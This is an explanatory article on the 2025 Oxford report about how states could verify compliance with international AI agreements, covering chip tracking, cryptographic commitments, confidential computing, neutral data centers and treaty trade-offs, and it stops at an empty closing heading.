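# The Oxford report "Verification for International AI Governance" (Harack et al., 2025)

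## The problem the report sets out to solve

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check whether other states keep agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published it on 3 July 2025. Its 27 authors come from universities, think tanks and AI safety organizations. Each contributed ideas or text but does not necessarily endorse every claim. They reviewed the literature on cryptography, machine learning and international relations and talked informally with people in those fields. They ran no experiments, so their claims about what is workable within a few years are informed judgments.

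Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need heavy investment first. Rules for AI development and use inside data centers would need such investment, and states could learn to check them within a few years of serious effort. Detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive settings, especially weapons, face both technical and political barriers, which limits the prospects for agreement. The report also finds that research and policy work done now can make later agreements cheaper and safer to check.

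### Why states need to check

"Verification for International AI Governance" defines verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement assess whether the others comply. In the report's terms, the Prover is the state that tries to show its compliance, and the Verifier is the state or institution that checks it. In a mutual treaty, each state plays both roles.

Their case for its importance starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Two states would both gain from restraint, but each gains more by cheating while the other holds back. Suppose each earns 3 points a year when both keep a deal and 1 when neither does, while a state that cheats on a faithful partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0. In a single round, cheating wins. Over many years it depends on how long the cheating goes unnoticed. Let $\delta$ be the weight a state gives next year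 relative to this one, and $n$ the number of years before the partner notices and stops cooperating for good. Keeping the deal then pays at least as well as cheating when

$$\delta^n \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If its partner would notice cheating after one year, a state that values next year half as much as this one will comply. If detection takes ten years, the state must value next year at about 93 percent of this one. Quick detection can therefore make up for a state's impatience, as Harack and colleagues note in discussing repeated games. Detection achieves nothing unless the partner responds, and they leave enforcement mostly to others.

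States demand more verification when they have more to lose from violations. They took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they first had to work out how to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect AI to resemble the chemical case, or to be harder, because of its potential military value.

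### What inspection gives away

An inspector who enters a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, made this transparency-security tradeoff the center of a formal model, in which one state may arm in secret and another tries to catch it. The first state keeps a deal when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k.$$

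The right side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs $k$ and succeeds in any one period with probability $\lambda$. $W$ is what the newly armed state could expect from a conflict, and $V$ is what it gets if the deal collapses. On the left, $S$ is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if its arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the other side detects the attempt earlier, which happens with probability $\tau$.

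Inspections make cheating less attractive by making it easier to detect. But they can also give the inspector an advantage over the inspected state in a later conflict. If that advantage is large, any inspection good enough to catch cheating also gives the inspector a reason to break the deal and exploit what it has learned, so no level of openness prevents both cheating and exploitation.

Coe and Vaynman found the pattern in three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The limits that succeeded in that period covered large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements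 likewise covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself.

It is also hard for a state to prove that no secret team anywhere in its territory is working on a banned AI system, because the Verifier would have to rule out every place where such a team might be. Proving that it has a nuclear weapon is simpler, since it can detonate one. Harack and colleagues apply partial remedies from arms control to AI. States declare their sites and activities, which gives inspectors specific claims to test, and the other side looks separately for omissions. Verification is much easier if the banned activity needs a scarce input. Once a state has accounted for nearly all of its supply, little remains for a secret project, unless the state has also been producing the input in secret.

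### Why the authors settle on chips

Compute, the specialized chips on which developers build and run models, is such an input for AI. A model goes through roughly three stages: training, which creates it from large amounts of data; fine-tuning, which adjusts its behavior; and inference, when people use it to do work. An agreement might regulate any of these, for instance by capping the size of a training run or requiring a model to pass safety tests before use.

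Outsiders can already see much of the physical infrastructure of AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, last updated in November 2026, uses satellite images and permits to estimate sites' computing capacity, power demand and construction times. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add heat signatures, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers as tools. They also note that a state could evade detection by putting a data center underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water, or by concealing purchases behind shell companies.

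Even a perfect satellite view of a data center would not show whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that power consumption would seldom identify a workload reliably when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. Spies and hackers sometimes learn more, but no state can count on its rival's security staying weak, and both sides of a treaty need to be able to check compliance. A government that does catch a violation may also have to keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose its source. Nuclear agreements before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on unilateral monitoring, but Harack and colleagues conclude that for rules about what a computer calculates, such monitoring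 can only support inspections and other forms of cooperation.

They build that cooperation on chips because the alternatives are worse. Nobody can easily prove that a dataset has not been copied. Algorithms are closely guarded secrets, and controlling them would mean controlling the people who know them. The literature is divided on how well verification could rely on people. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work, while the Oxford report, which Scher also co-wrote, warns that a determined state would staff a secret project with loyalists and keep them away from interviewers.

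Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and they come from a narrow supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. But Harack et al. acknowledge that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover those cards too or limit what they can do.

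### Four pessimistic assumptions

A verification scheme that works only under friendly conditions would be of little use in a treaty meant to last. Harack and colleagues therefore assume four things that make their task harder:

- Developers can train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Small data centers then need checking as well as large ones, and the Verifier has to be able to tell whether jobs in different places and at different times belong to the same model.
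- Algorithms improve quickly, so a given number of chips yields ever more capable models. The scheme has to extend to fairly small models, in large numbers.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. Checks must not leak that work, and in some cases must not even reveal where the chips are.
- Treaties may regulate those secret uses in detail. Negotiators then cannot solve the secrecy problem by exempting the armed forces.

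The assumption about scattered training, which looked cautious in 2025, now looks fairly realistic. Lockwood, in *multicluster training*, notes that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters of chips for GPT-4.5. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that a Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly supply. The method lets separate groups of chips work longer between exchanges of data. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, it reached an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

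A model with 12 billion parameters is small next to DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion. But Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem* found it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

Training a model of DeepSeek v3's size over typical home internet connections would take 5,000 years with a simple method, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, although newer techniques sharply cut the required bandwidth. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, relays Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized runs are improving fast but will probably not rival the compute of frontier ones. This is somewhat reassuring about loose groups of volunteers, but much less so about a state that owns its data centers and can lay its own cable.

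The Google work is also relevant to algorithmic progress. In simulated runs across eight data centers, better algorithms cut the bandwidth needed more than 200-fold, from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Scher and Thiergart had considered it especially promising to restrict the bandwidth between groups of chips, leaving enough for inference but too little for training. That proposal relies on training needing more bandwidth than inference, and every such improvement narrows the gap. The result shows how quickly a physical sign of training can fade, though it does not measure how much more capable a model becomes for the same compute, which is the kind of progress Harack et al. mainly had in mind.

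### The skeptics, and a reply

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe had argued in "Dual Use Deception" (2023) that AI is close to the worst possible subject for arms control. They sort technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone".

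Vaynman and Volpe's evidence covers 24 technologies. Enriching uranium for a bomb looks much like enriching it for a power plant, yet states accepted nuclear inspections, in part because a civilian nuclear site reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. By contrast, American and Soviet negotiators tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses used satellites. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to limit military AI to fail too, because checking a military system would require access to its inner workings, and states would refuse for fear of what else that access would reveal.

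Harack and colleagues answer in a footnote that earlier work of this kind did not examine privacy-preserving technologies. Their reply to a long argument is short, but it addresses the cause of the dead zone, which is that closer inspection normally discloses more. If a computer could run the Verifier's test on the Prover's secret data and release only the result, a state could submit to a very close inspection and give away almost nothing. The report calls the ideal form of this "verifiable confidential computing". In *AI Verification*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, Harack (2026) again bases the case on new tools that let states and firms avoid exposing their secrets.

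The anti-satellite talks are weak evidence against this, since the negotiators had no such tools to offer. Still, the reply mostly shifts the difficulty, because both governments now have to trust the machine that runs the test. A general who would not let a foreign inspector into the building may not let in foreign hardware either. Technology is also not the only thing that decides these cases. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues, according to a New Books Network summary, that political uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, can make arms control between rivals possible.

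### The scheme the authors started from

Much of the technical thinking goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Prover would keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the Prover to match every snapshot to a transcript. The two sides would check, without exposing the contents, that the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

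Harack and colleagues say this scheme was the primary inspiration for much of their report, including its central design. They use the same roles, Prover and Verifier, and plan for the same kind of opponent, a "covert adversary" that cheats whenever it can still appear compliant. They also cite Shavit's calculations of how many inspectors random sampling would take. They do not use the snapshots because they depend on chip features that were not yet available.

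Shavit acknowledged other gaps. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, the system cannot detect small training runs, and once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware. The Oxford report assumes that training could be dispersed and that armies would use the resulting models, so its design also had to cover small sites and inference, preferably with hardware that states could already buy or soon build.

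## How a state could prove what its data centers computed

In the Oxford report's scheme, a state runs its AI work in secret on its own hardware, while the machines issue short strings that identify exactly what data they processed. Later, the state opens the data inside a guarded site, shows that it matches the strings, and lets the other side's tests run on it there. As of 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no system that did all this, but they think existing techniques come close.

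### Commitments, attestation and confidential computing

A cryptographic commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data. The usual tool is a hash function $H$, which turns any file into a string of fixed length and is practically impossible to run backward. To commit to data $m$, the Prover picks a random number $r$ and hands over

$$c = H(r, m).$$

The Verifier can learn nothing useful about $m$ from the string, and the random number stops the Verifier from guessing likely files and testing each guess. When the Prover later reveals $r$ and $m$, the Verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with $c$. Changing a single number in the data would produce a different string. Harack and colleagues suggest committing to the same data with several hash functions at once, so that a cheating Prover would have to break all of them.

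A commitment cannot show that the data came from the computation in question, because a Prover could commit to an innocent training run and carry out a different one. Remote attestation partly solves this problem. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of the software it is running, and the Verifier can check the signature remotely, without knowing where the chip is. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) uses this method for private chats with AI models in the cloud. The remote machine proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip in confidential mode, and only that protected machine decrypts the messages. The method is reliable only if the key stays secret, since anyone who extracts it can forge the signature.

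Confidential computing builds on attestation by also using hardware to shield code and data from outsiders, including the machine's operator. Two parties can each load their secrets, approve the code that will handle them, and receive only the agreed output. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer confidential computing.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a claim about hidden data is true, could in principle prove what a data center computed without a trusted chip. Harack and colleagues consider them far too slow for large AI workloads, but they acknowledge that dramatic progress could make many of the report's conclusions outdated.

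### From inspection to deletion

The report's ideal, verifiable confidential computing, hides everything the Prover does but lets the Prover prove it later, "exactly and completely". Completeness is the harder part, because existing methods of "verifiable computing" can prove that a machine did a given calculation, but a treaty also needs proof that it did no others.

Both sides therefore begin by inspecting the hardware, in the Prover's data center and in the neutral one. Inspectors compare the chips, cabling and layout with what the Prover declared. They install seals, cameras and other sensors that would detect tampering but not record the calculations. They return for repairs, for random checks, or when the Verifier demands it. Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal little sensitive information, because a visitor sees racks and cables. But with millions of AI chips in the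 world, inspectors could not examine all of them often. Between visits, the machines could answer cryptographic challenges every few seconds, leaving little time to alter a machine unnoticed. A missed answer would not by itself prove cheating, since AI chips often break down.

The two sides also have to control what enters and leaves the building. They could cut all outside connections or route traffic through a monitored gateway. The gateway could also use keys from both sides to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither side can read a copy alone. None of these measures is foolproof, since a Prover might hide information in digits that look like noise.

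The Prover then trains or runs its models and keeps complete records, while the Verifier receives a stream of commitments. To prove compliance, the Prover sends the records in encrypted form to the neutral data center, where protected machines decrypt them, recompute the hashes and look for mismatches. If the Prover leaves something out, a commitment will have no matching data.

The Verifier's tests might then search the training data for banned material or check the finished model for dangerous abilities. They might also repeat part of the training, as in Shavit's scheme, and compare the weights, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

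Some of the test content may need to be kept secret from the Prover. As Harack points out in his Lawfare article, a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a Prover who knew the questions could train a model to pass the test. But the Prover also needs assurance that the tests will not leak its secrets. The proposed compromise is to let both sides review the testing code while keeping at least some of the test content hidden.

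Limiting the output also reduces what can leak. A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers can leak at most a thousand bits, a tiny fraction of the size of a large model. But that is enough to reveal an encryption key or the coordinates of a base, so negotiators would also have to limit the number of questions. After the results are released, the machines delete the data, and both sides verify the deletion.

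### Where the neutral data center would stand

A third country or an international institution would run the neutral data center, and nothing would go in or out without both parties' agreement. Harack and colleagues lean toward a host not closely aligned with either party. Each party might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines on its own if it feared they would be seized. Having several centers in different countries would prevent one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its site.

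States could also train or run models there. The tests would then run on neighboring machines, so the data would not have to leave the building. A state that quit the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there.

Harack and colleagues say construction of these centers could plausibly start immediately, but that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call the centers' development "a major crux". The whole scheme depends on these centers because they are the only places where machines can access both sides' secrets at the same time. Cutting a center off from outside networks would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for the two governments to check that the monitoring equipment inside still reports accurately.

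### How many checks are enough

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a Prover commits to a training run in 100,000 segments and that 1 percent of them break a rule, for instance by using banned data. After receiving the commitments, the Verifier picks 300 segments at random. If every check of a bad segment succeeds, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

The Verifier has then examined 0.3 percent of the run. If the run had ten times as many segments, the Verifier would need to check almost the same number, so the share it must check shrinks as runs grow.

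Random checks work much less well against rare violations. If only 0.1 percent of the segments are bad, 300 checks find at least one about 26 percent of the time, and the Verifier needs roughly 3,000 checks to restore the 95 percent chance. If only one of the 100,000 segments is bad, 300 checks miss it 99.7 percent of the time. This matters wherever a small computation can do great harm, such as a few answers that help someone build a weapon. Imperfect tests also lower the odds of detection. If a check recognizes only half of the bad segments it is applied to, the original 95 percent falls to about 78 percent.

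Checking individual segments cannot reveal violations of some rules. A cap on compute applies to the total, so every segment of an oversized training run can appear compliant. To detect such a run, the Verifier would also have to link the segments belonging to each model and account for all the time the chips were running. Sampling does not cover undeclared chips either.

### Two ways to produce the commitments

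Confidential computing could supply the commitments directly, with chips attesting to the code they run and committing to its inputs and outputs. Some leading chips already have this feature, so states could introduce it quickly for part of their compute. Older chips without it would stay outside the scheme or need replacing.

The alternative is new network devices that commit to all traffic passing between machines. They would keep a full copy for the Prover and send only commitments to the Verifier. This works with chips that have no security features, so it is attractive for hardware that states already own. But chips are grouped into pods of dozens to hundreds that work on the same task, and the chips inside a pod exchange too much data for these devices to record. Harack and colleagues would therefore place the devices at the edges of pods or of the whole data center. The Verifier would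 then know what entered and left a pod, but would have to infer or recompute what happened inside.

Engineers still have to find out whether fast network equipment can be made trustworthy, or whether slower equipment that both sides trust would delay the data center's work. One suggestion is to install two or three independently designed devices, supplied by the Prover, the Verifier and perhaps a third party, and raise an alarm whenever their commitments differ. States could also use confidential computing and network verification together, so that someone who stole the AI chips' keys would still have to deceive the network devices. But Harack and colleagues warn that complex combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways.

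### Why the authors prefer hardware outside the chip

Many earlier proposals, including Shavit's, would build new verification features into the AI chips themselves. Harack and colleagues see the appeal but doubt that rival states could trust such chips. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two chips are identical, either, so a state could take apart a few dozen, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the others contain a back door. Sampling would help if cheating required many altered chips, but a single one might be enough to breach a protected cluster.

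The rivals could instead watch the chips being designed and made. That would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and their governments would probably treat the loss as a security threat. A device outside the chip performs a narrower task than the chip, so manufacturers can use older technology that is simple enough for both sides to inspect or to produce together. The authors think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new chips.

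This argument also counts against the report's quickest route, which relies on a chip's existing security features, because a back door in those would be just as hard to find as one in a new feature. Network hardware does not remove the difficulty, because the neutral data center still needs confidential computing. States could perhaps equip it with slower chips that both sides can inspect. These might be fast enough for small samples, but probably not for repeating large parts of a leading training run.

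In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more even-handed about the choice between on-chip features and outside devices. They expect on-chip features to leave the smallest margin of error eventually, and they value outside devices mainly because technicians could add some of them to chips already in use. Their plan includes both, along with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, so that the agreement doesn't depend on any single method.

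### What the demonstrations have shown

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested part of this on a very small scale with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes how GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. A researcher wrote the test using made-up copies of both, the two organizations reviewed and signed the code, and the test ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Only the authorized researcher received the result.

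The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, and writing and approving the test took all but 71 seconds of that. Participants complained of too much technical detail and wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser. A government would probably want the detail, at least the first time. The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher, and Trask and colleagues expected larger clusters to create new ways for information to leak.

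In August 2026, a similar test used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, confirm that the test ran on Google's cloud, so one of the parties supplied the building and the machines. Commercial partners can accept that arrangement, but a neutral data center is meant to avoid it.

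Harack wrote in April 2026 that the 2024 approach "could be applied at scale today". The Gemini test makes that more believable for company models. But both trials cover only the last stage of the Oxford scheme, in which one side runs its tests on the other side's model. Neither tested whether a data center had declared everything it computed, or whether the model under test was the one in use outside the trial.

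### Commercial secrets and state secrets

In the Lawfare article, Harack says confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but not reliable enough for state secrets. Industry built it for business customers, and he would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues expect that hardware-based checks, whether on the chip or outside it, will remain possible to circumvent until research has made substantial progress.

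The Oxford report proposes surrounding the machines with inspections, sensors and guards, so that an attacker never gets undisturbed access. This is plausible for one small neutral center but harder for the Prover's own data centers, where the Prover employs the technicians and has ample opportunity to look for a weakness.

China may not have AI chips of its own that support confidential computing. The only chips that Harack and colleagues name as having it are Nvidia's. They say that new on-chip features might require Huawei's cooperation, but they give no evidence that Huawei's AI chips offer anything comparable. If Huawei's chips do not, China could use network devices in its domestic data centers, since the scheme strictly needs confidential computing only in the neutral center. But if the neutral center used Nvidia chips, China would be trusting an American company's chips and keys with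 its secrets. The 2024 trial relied on attestation services run by Nvidia and Microsoft. Trask and colleagues note that others could run such a service, but the parties would have to trust whoever ran it, and the key would still be in a chip that China could not fully inspect.

### Agents and outside tools

Harack and colleagues admit that their scheme cannot by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. They could treat this as one limitation among several in 2025, but AI agents that browse, run programs and call other services are now common, so the limitation affects a large share of what data centers do.

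Suppose an agent sends a request to a server abroad and acts on the reply. The Prover can commit to both messages, and the Verifier can later read them in the neutral center. But nobody can establish what the foreign server did with the request. It might have run a forbidden model, or stored data that the agent was sending out of the data center. The Verifier also can't reliably reproduce the exchange, because the server may answer differently the next time. Harack and colleagues call the resulting problems "potentially unresolvable".

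A treaty might manage part of this by requiring sensitive agents to use only tools inside the inspected data center, or recorded copies of web pages. Developers could probably accept that for much of their training. But it would heavily restrict agents meant to deal with the outside world, which are the ones a treaty on AI use would most need to cover.

### Flaws in the cryptography itself

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It says the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic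 cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the affected standards are weaker than expected or completely broken.

The statement therefore doesn't show that the Oxford scheme has failed. Commitments rely on hash functions and attestation relies on digital signatures, and a flaw in one kind of algorithm doesn't necessarily affect the other. Harack and colleagues also expected to replace individual algorithms with post-quantum ones, and considered the overhead minor compared with that of running large AI models. Johnson reports that separate work by Anthropic found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though not serious enough to stop using them.

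Engineers can quickly replace an algorithm in software, but a key or algorithm fixed in a chip may last as long as the chip. New algorithms also cannot protect old records. Someone who copied encrypted files on their way to the neutral center could read them if the encryption were later broken. A Prover who learned to defeat the hash function before opening its records could substitute false ones, which is a good reason to use several hash functions and keep the delay before opening short.

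The statement gives more reason to doubt Harack and colleagues' general confidence in cryptography. They call the cryptography behind the internet "profoundly reliable", partly because so many people who would profit from breaking it have failed. The two companies said the newly discovered flaws had always been there, and reported them to the US government before telling the public. In a treaty between rivals, the state with the better AI could be the first to find such a flaw and would have good reason to keep it secret.

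## What governments would have to decide, and what the report recommends

Even if the scheme worked, governments would have to decide what to apply it to and what to give up for it. Harack and colleagues devote the third part of their report to these decisions. Most of them involve a trade-off between the Verifier's confidence and either the Prover's secrecy or its freedom to leave.

### Which stage and which chips

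A treaty could set rules for training, fine-tuning or inference. Harack and colleagues lean toward regulating the early stages and the chips. They think states can make more durable deals about the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than about power itself, such as tanks. Preventing the training of a dangerous model would also remove the need to supervise its users.

But rules on training can't separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. A model that can find security flaws helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them, and it cannot distinguish between the two. A treaty that banned such models would also deprive defenders of them. A treaty that restricted only their use would require checks on who asked for what, and those checks would reveal far more about companies and armies. States can combine the stages to some extent by banning certain data from training and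 later testing models for knowledge they could only have learned from that data.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, strongly favors early control. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in training, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. People could keep using today's safe applications, but everyone would go without more capable models until the coalition's members thought it safe to continue.

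Negotiators also have to decide how much hardware to cover. When the Oxford report came out, a few million leading AI chips existed. Including older AI chips and consumer graphics cards would add far more, many of them without the security features that the quickest version of the scheme needs. The report suggests that states could start with the newest chips and cover others later, though this would leave much AI work unregulated at first.

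The report illustrates the problem with a state in which perfect checks cover 80 percent of the computing hardware. According to the report, how much the other side should worry about the rest depends on what the treaty is for. A state that means to cheat will use the unchecked 20 percent, so the checks do not give an 80 percent chance of catching a violation. The Verifier therefore has to consider what the state could do with that remainder.

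Suppose the state has a million leading chips, of which 200,000 go unchecked. The largest models of early 2025 took tens of thousands of chips to train. The unchecked chips are several times that number, so a ban on training such models would be nearly worthless. A treaty meant to keep the two sides' computing power roughly equal might still work, since an unchecked share of known size limits how far either side can pull ahead. No arms control treaty has offered certainty. US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the missile treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

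### How long to wait, and who may look

The Verifier wants to check soon after the event, while the Prover usually prefers to wait because many secrets lose value with age. But waiting weakens deterrence, as the earlier example of repeated cooperation shows. Cheating came to light after one year in that example, and sealing the records for two more years would raise the weight a state must give next year for cooperation to hold from 50 percent to about 79 percent.

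Harack and colleagues suggest a gradual compromise, which they call cryptographic escrow. A state makes a cryptographic commitment to sensitive information, such as a list of its sites, and reveals it later in pieces. The Prover can't alter the list in the meantime, but the Verifier must accept not knowing what is on it. The parties could begin with long delays and shorten them as they grow more confident.

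Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results. The Verifier may then want a human assessor to look at the data, since a person can notice things that nobody thought to test for. The Prover will object that the assessor will remember the data, whereas engineers can provably erase it from a computer's memory.

The report proposes putting the assessor in the neutral data center, showing them only what the Prover agrees to show, and letting out only a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. Afterwards, the assessor might have to avoid working in government or at leading AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, the assessor would live and work for years at a site cut off from outside networks. The authors think this would be unworkable in most situations, but would keep it as an option for a dispute that might otherwise end the treaty. Assessors could see the most sensitive material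 early in their term and do routine work for the rest of it, so that the isolation would waste less of their time.

Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms, so there is some precedent for human inspection. But nobody can read a petabyte of training data, so for very large files a human assessor may add little to what the software finds. Assessors would be more useful for short documents, such as a plan for how a model will carry out a task.

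### Who holds the licenses when a state leaves

Some proposals would let a chip run at full capability only with a license, a digital permission issued remotely. Licensing prevents violations, whereas the other checks detect them afterwards. But whoever issues the licenses has a great deal of power when a state quits the treaty.

If the Prover runs the licensing system and the Verifier only watches, the Prover can leave the treaty with all its chips working, which makes the treaty easier both to accept and to abandon. If the Verifier runs the system, a departing state may be left with chips it cannot switch on. That makes the treaty harder to break, but a rival could also interfere with the state's computing while the treaty is in force. Harack and colleagues compare a mutual version of this arrangement to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts being vulnerable to the other. How firmly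 the arrangement binds a state would depend on the hardware. Engineers might easily get around a lock on a rack of machines, but a lock inside the chip could be extremely difficult to remove.

States could also divide the power to issue licenses. If five parties each hold a key and all five must sign, each has a veto, and an attack that destroys one key would stop all future licenses. If any three keys are enough, the system still works if two are lost, but three parties can overrule the Prover. Keeping chips in a neutral data center abroad involves a similar tradeoff, because the risk of losing them gives a state a reason to stay in the agreement but also a reason not to put many chips there.

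The report finds some hope in the large number of choices, because a government that dislikes one term can ask for a concession on another. For example, a state might accept wider coverage of its chips in exchange for longer delays. Such trades work when the two sides care about different things. If both care most about the same secrets, having more issues to negotiate mainly gives a reluctant government more chances to stall.

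### Enforcement and political will

All of this assumes that someone will respond when a check fails. Harack and colleagues leave out most of that subject because the possible responses include nearly everything states do to one another, from diplomacy to sanctions and war. They also don't examine in detail why states would want such agreements. They think better verification gives negotiators more options, whatever the treaty.

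This is a fair way to limit a technical study that already runs to well over 100 pages, but it leaves a large gap. As Harack and his co-authors acknowledge, verification deters only a state that expects punishment, and a great power might conclude that its rivals would rather overlook a violation than start a trade war over it. Wasil and colleagues had also left for future work the questions of what the responses should be and how to keep them proportionate to the violation. Licenses, and hardware that shuts down when someone moves it, would enforce some rules automatically, but Harack and his co-authors do not claim that these would be enough to make a treaty credible.

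Domestic enforcement is a separate difficulty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay about another treaty proposal, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone an international treaty. This weakens the case for what the Oxford report calls indirect verification, in which an international body checks a country's regulators instead of its data centers. Provers tend to like this arrangement because it protects their secrets, but Verifiers tend to distrust it. The essay also offers a hopeful precedent from China's civil nuclear sector, where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries.

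### The recommendations

Scientists worked on nuclear verification for many years before the 1987 missile treaty relied on it. Harack and colleagues think AI verification is still at an early stage, and they list seven directions for research.

Three of the research directions concern the risk of someone breaking into the protected machines. Researchers should find out whether confidential computing can withstand extremely sophisticated cyberattacks, collect methods for inspecting and monitoring data center hardware, and draw up a realistic plan for the neutral data center. Another direction is to design and build the network devices that would issue commitments, since nobody had made them when the report appeared. Because no one can fully inspect a finished chip, the report also recommends studying how far inspection can go and whether rivals could manufacture chips together.

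The sixth direction is for armed forces that will not reveal where their computers are. Both sides would inspect and seal a small data center built into a standard shipping container, and the owner would then move it to a secret place. It would use a network that hides its location to keep sending proof that nobody had opened it. If contact stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

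The report calls this idea highly speculative and describes a possible attack on it. A Verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and see exactly when the container's sensors registered it. After repeating this a few times, the Verifier could work out the container's location. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but less precise sensors may be worse at detecting tampering.

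The last direction is to broaden the existing tests, most of which examine finished models. A treaty would also need tests for training data, algorithm code and exchanges with users. Elsewhere, the report describes a method for checking a state's declarations about its electricity grid. It could reveal a hidden data center without showing the Verifier the whole grid or showing the Prover what the Verifier's spies already know.

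Other recommendations require neither a treaty nor a rival's permission. Any institution can build verification tools in the open and pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws in them. It can also develop ways to check that a secret test measures what its owner claims and isn't a cover for stealing information. The report also recommends that each state write its own tests and keep part of them secret.

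The report also recommends that individual states build expertise, align their domestic rules with shared technical standards, and keep AI data centers away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment. Separating them costs little if a state plans for it before building a data center. A state that doesn't separate them may later have to move the machines or refuse the inspectors.

States could work together to track AI chips and the equipment used to make them, even if each state keeps its records private for now. They could also make it politically possible for academics and civil society groups from all countries to discuss verification, and share information with trusted partners while deciding when to join the discussions themselves.

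### What people have built since

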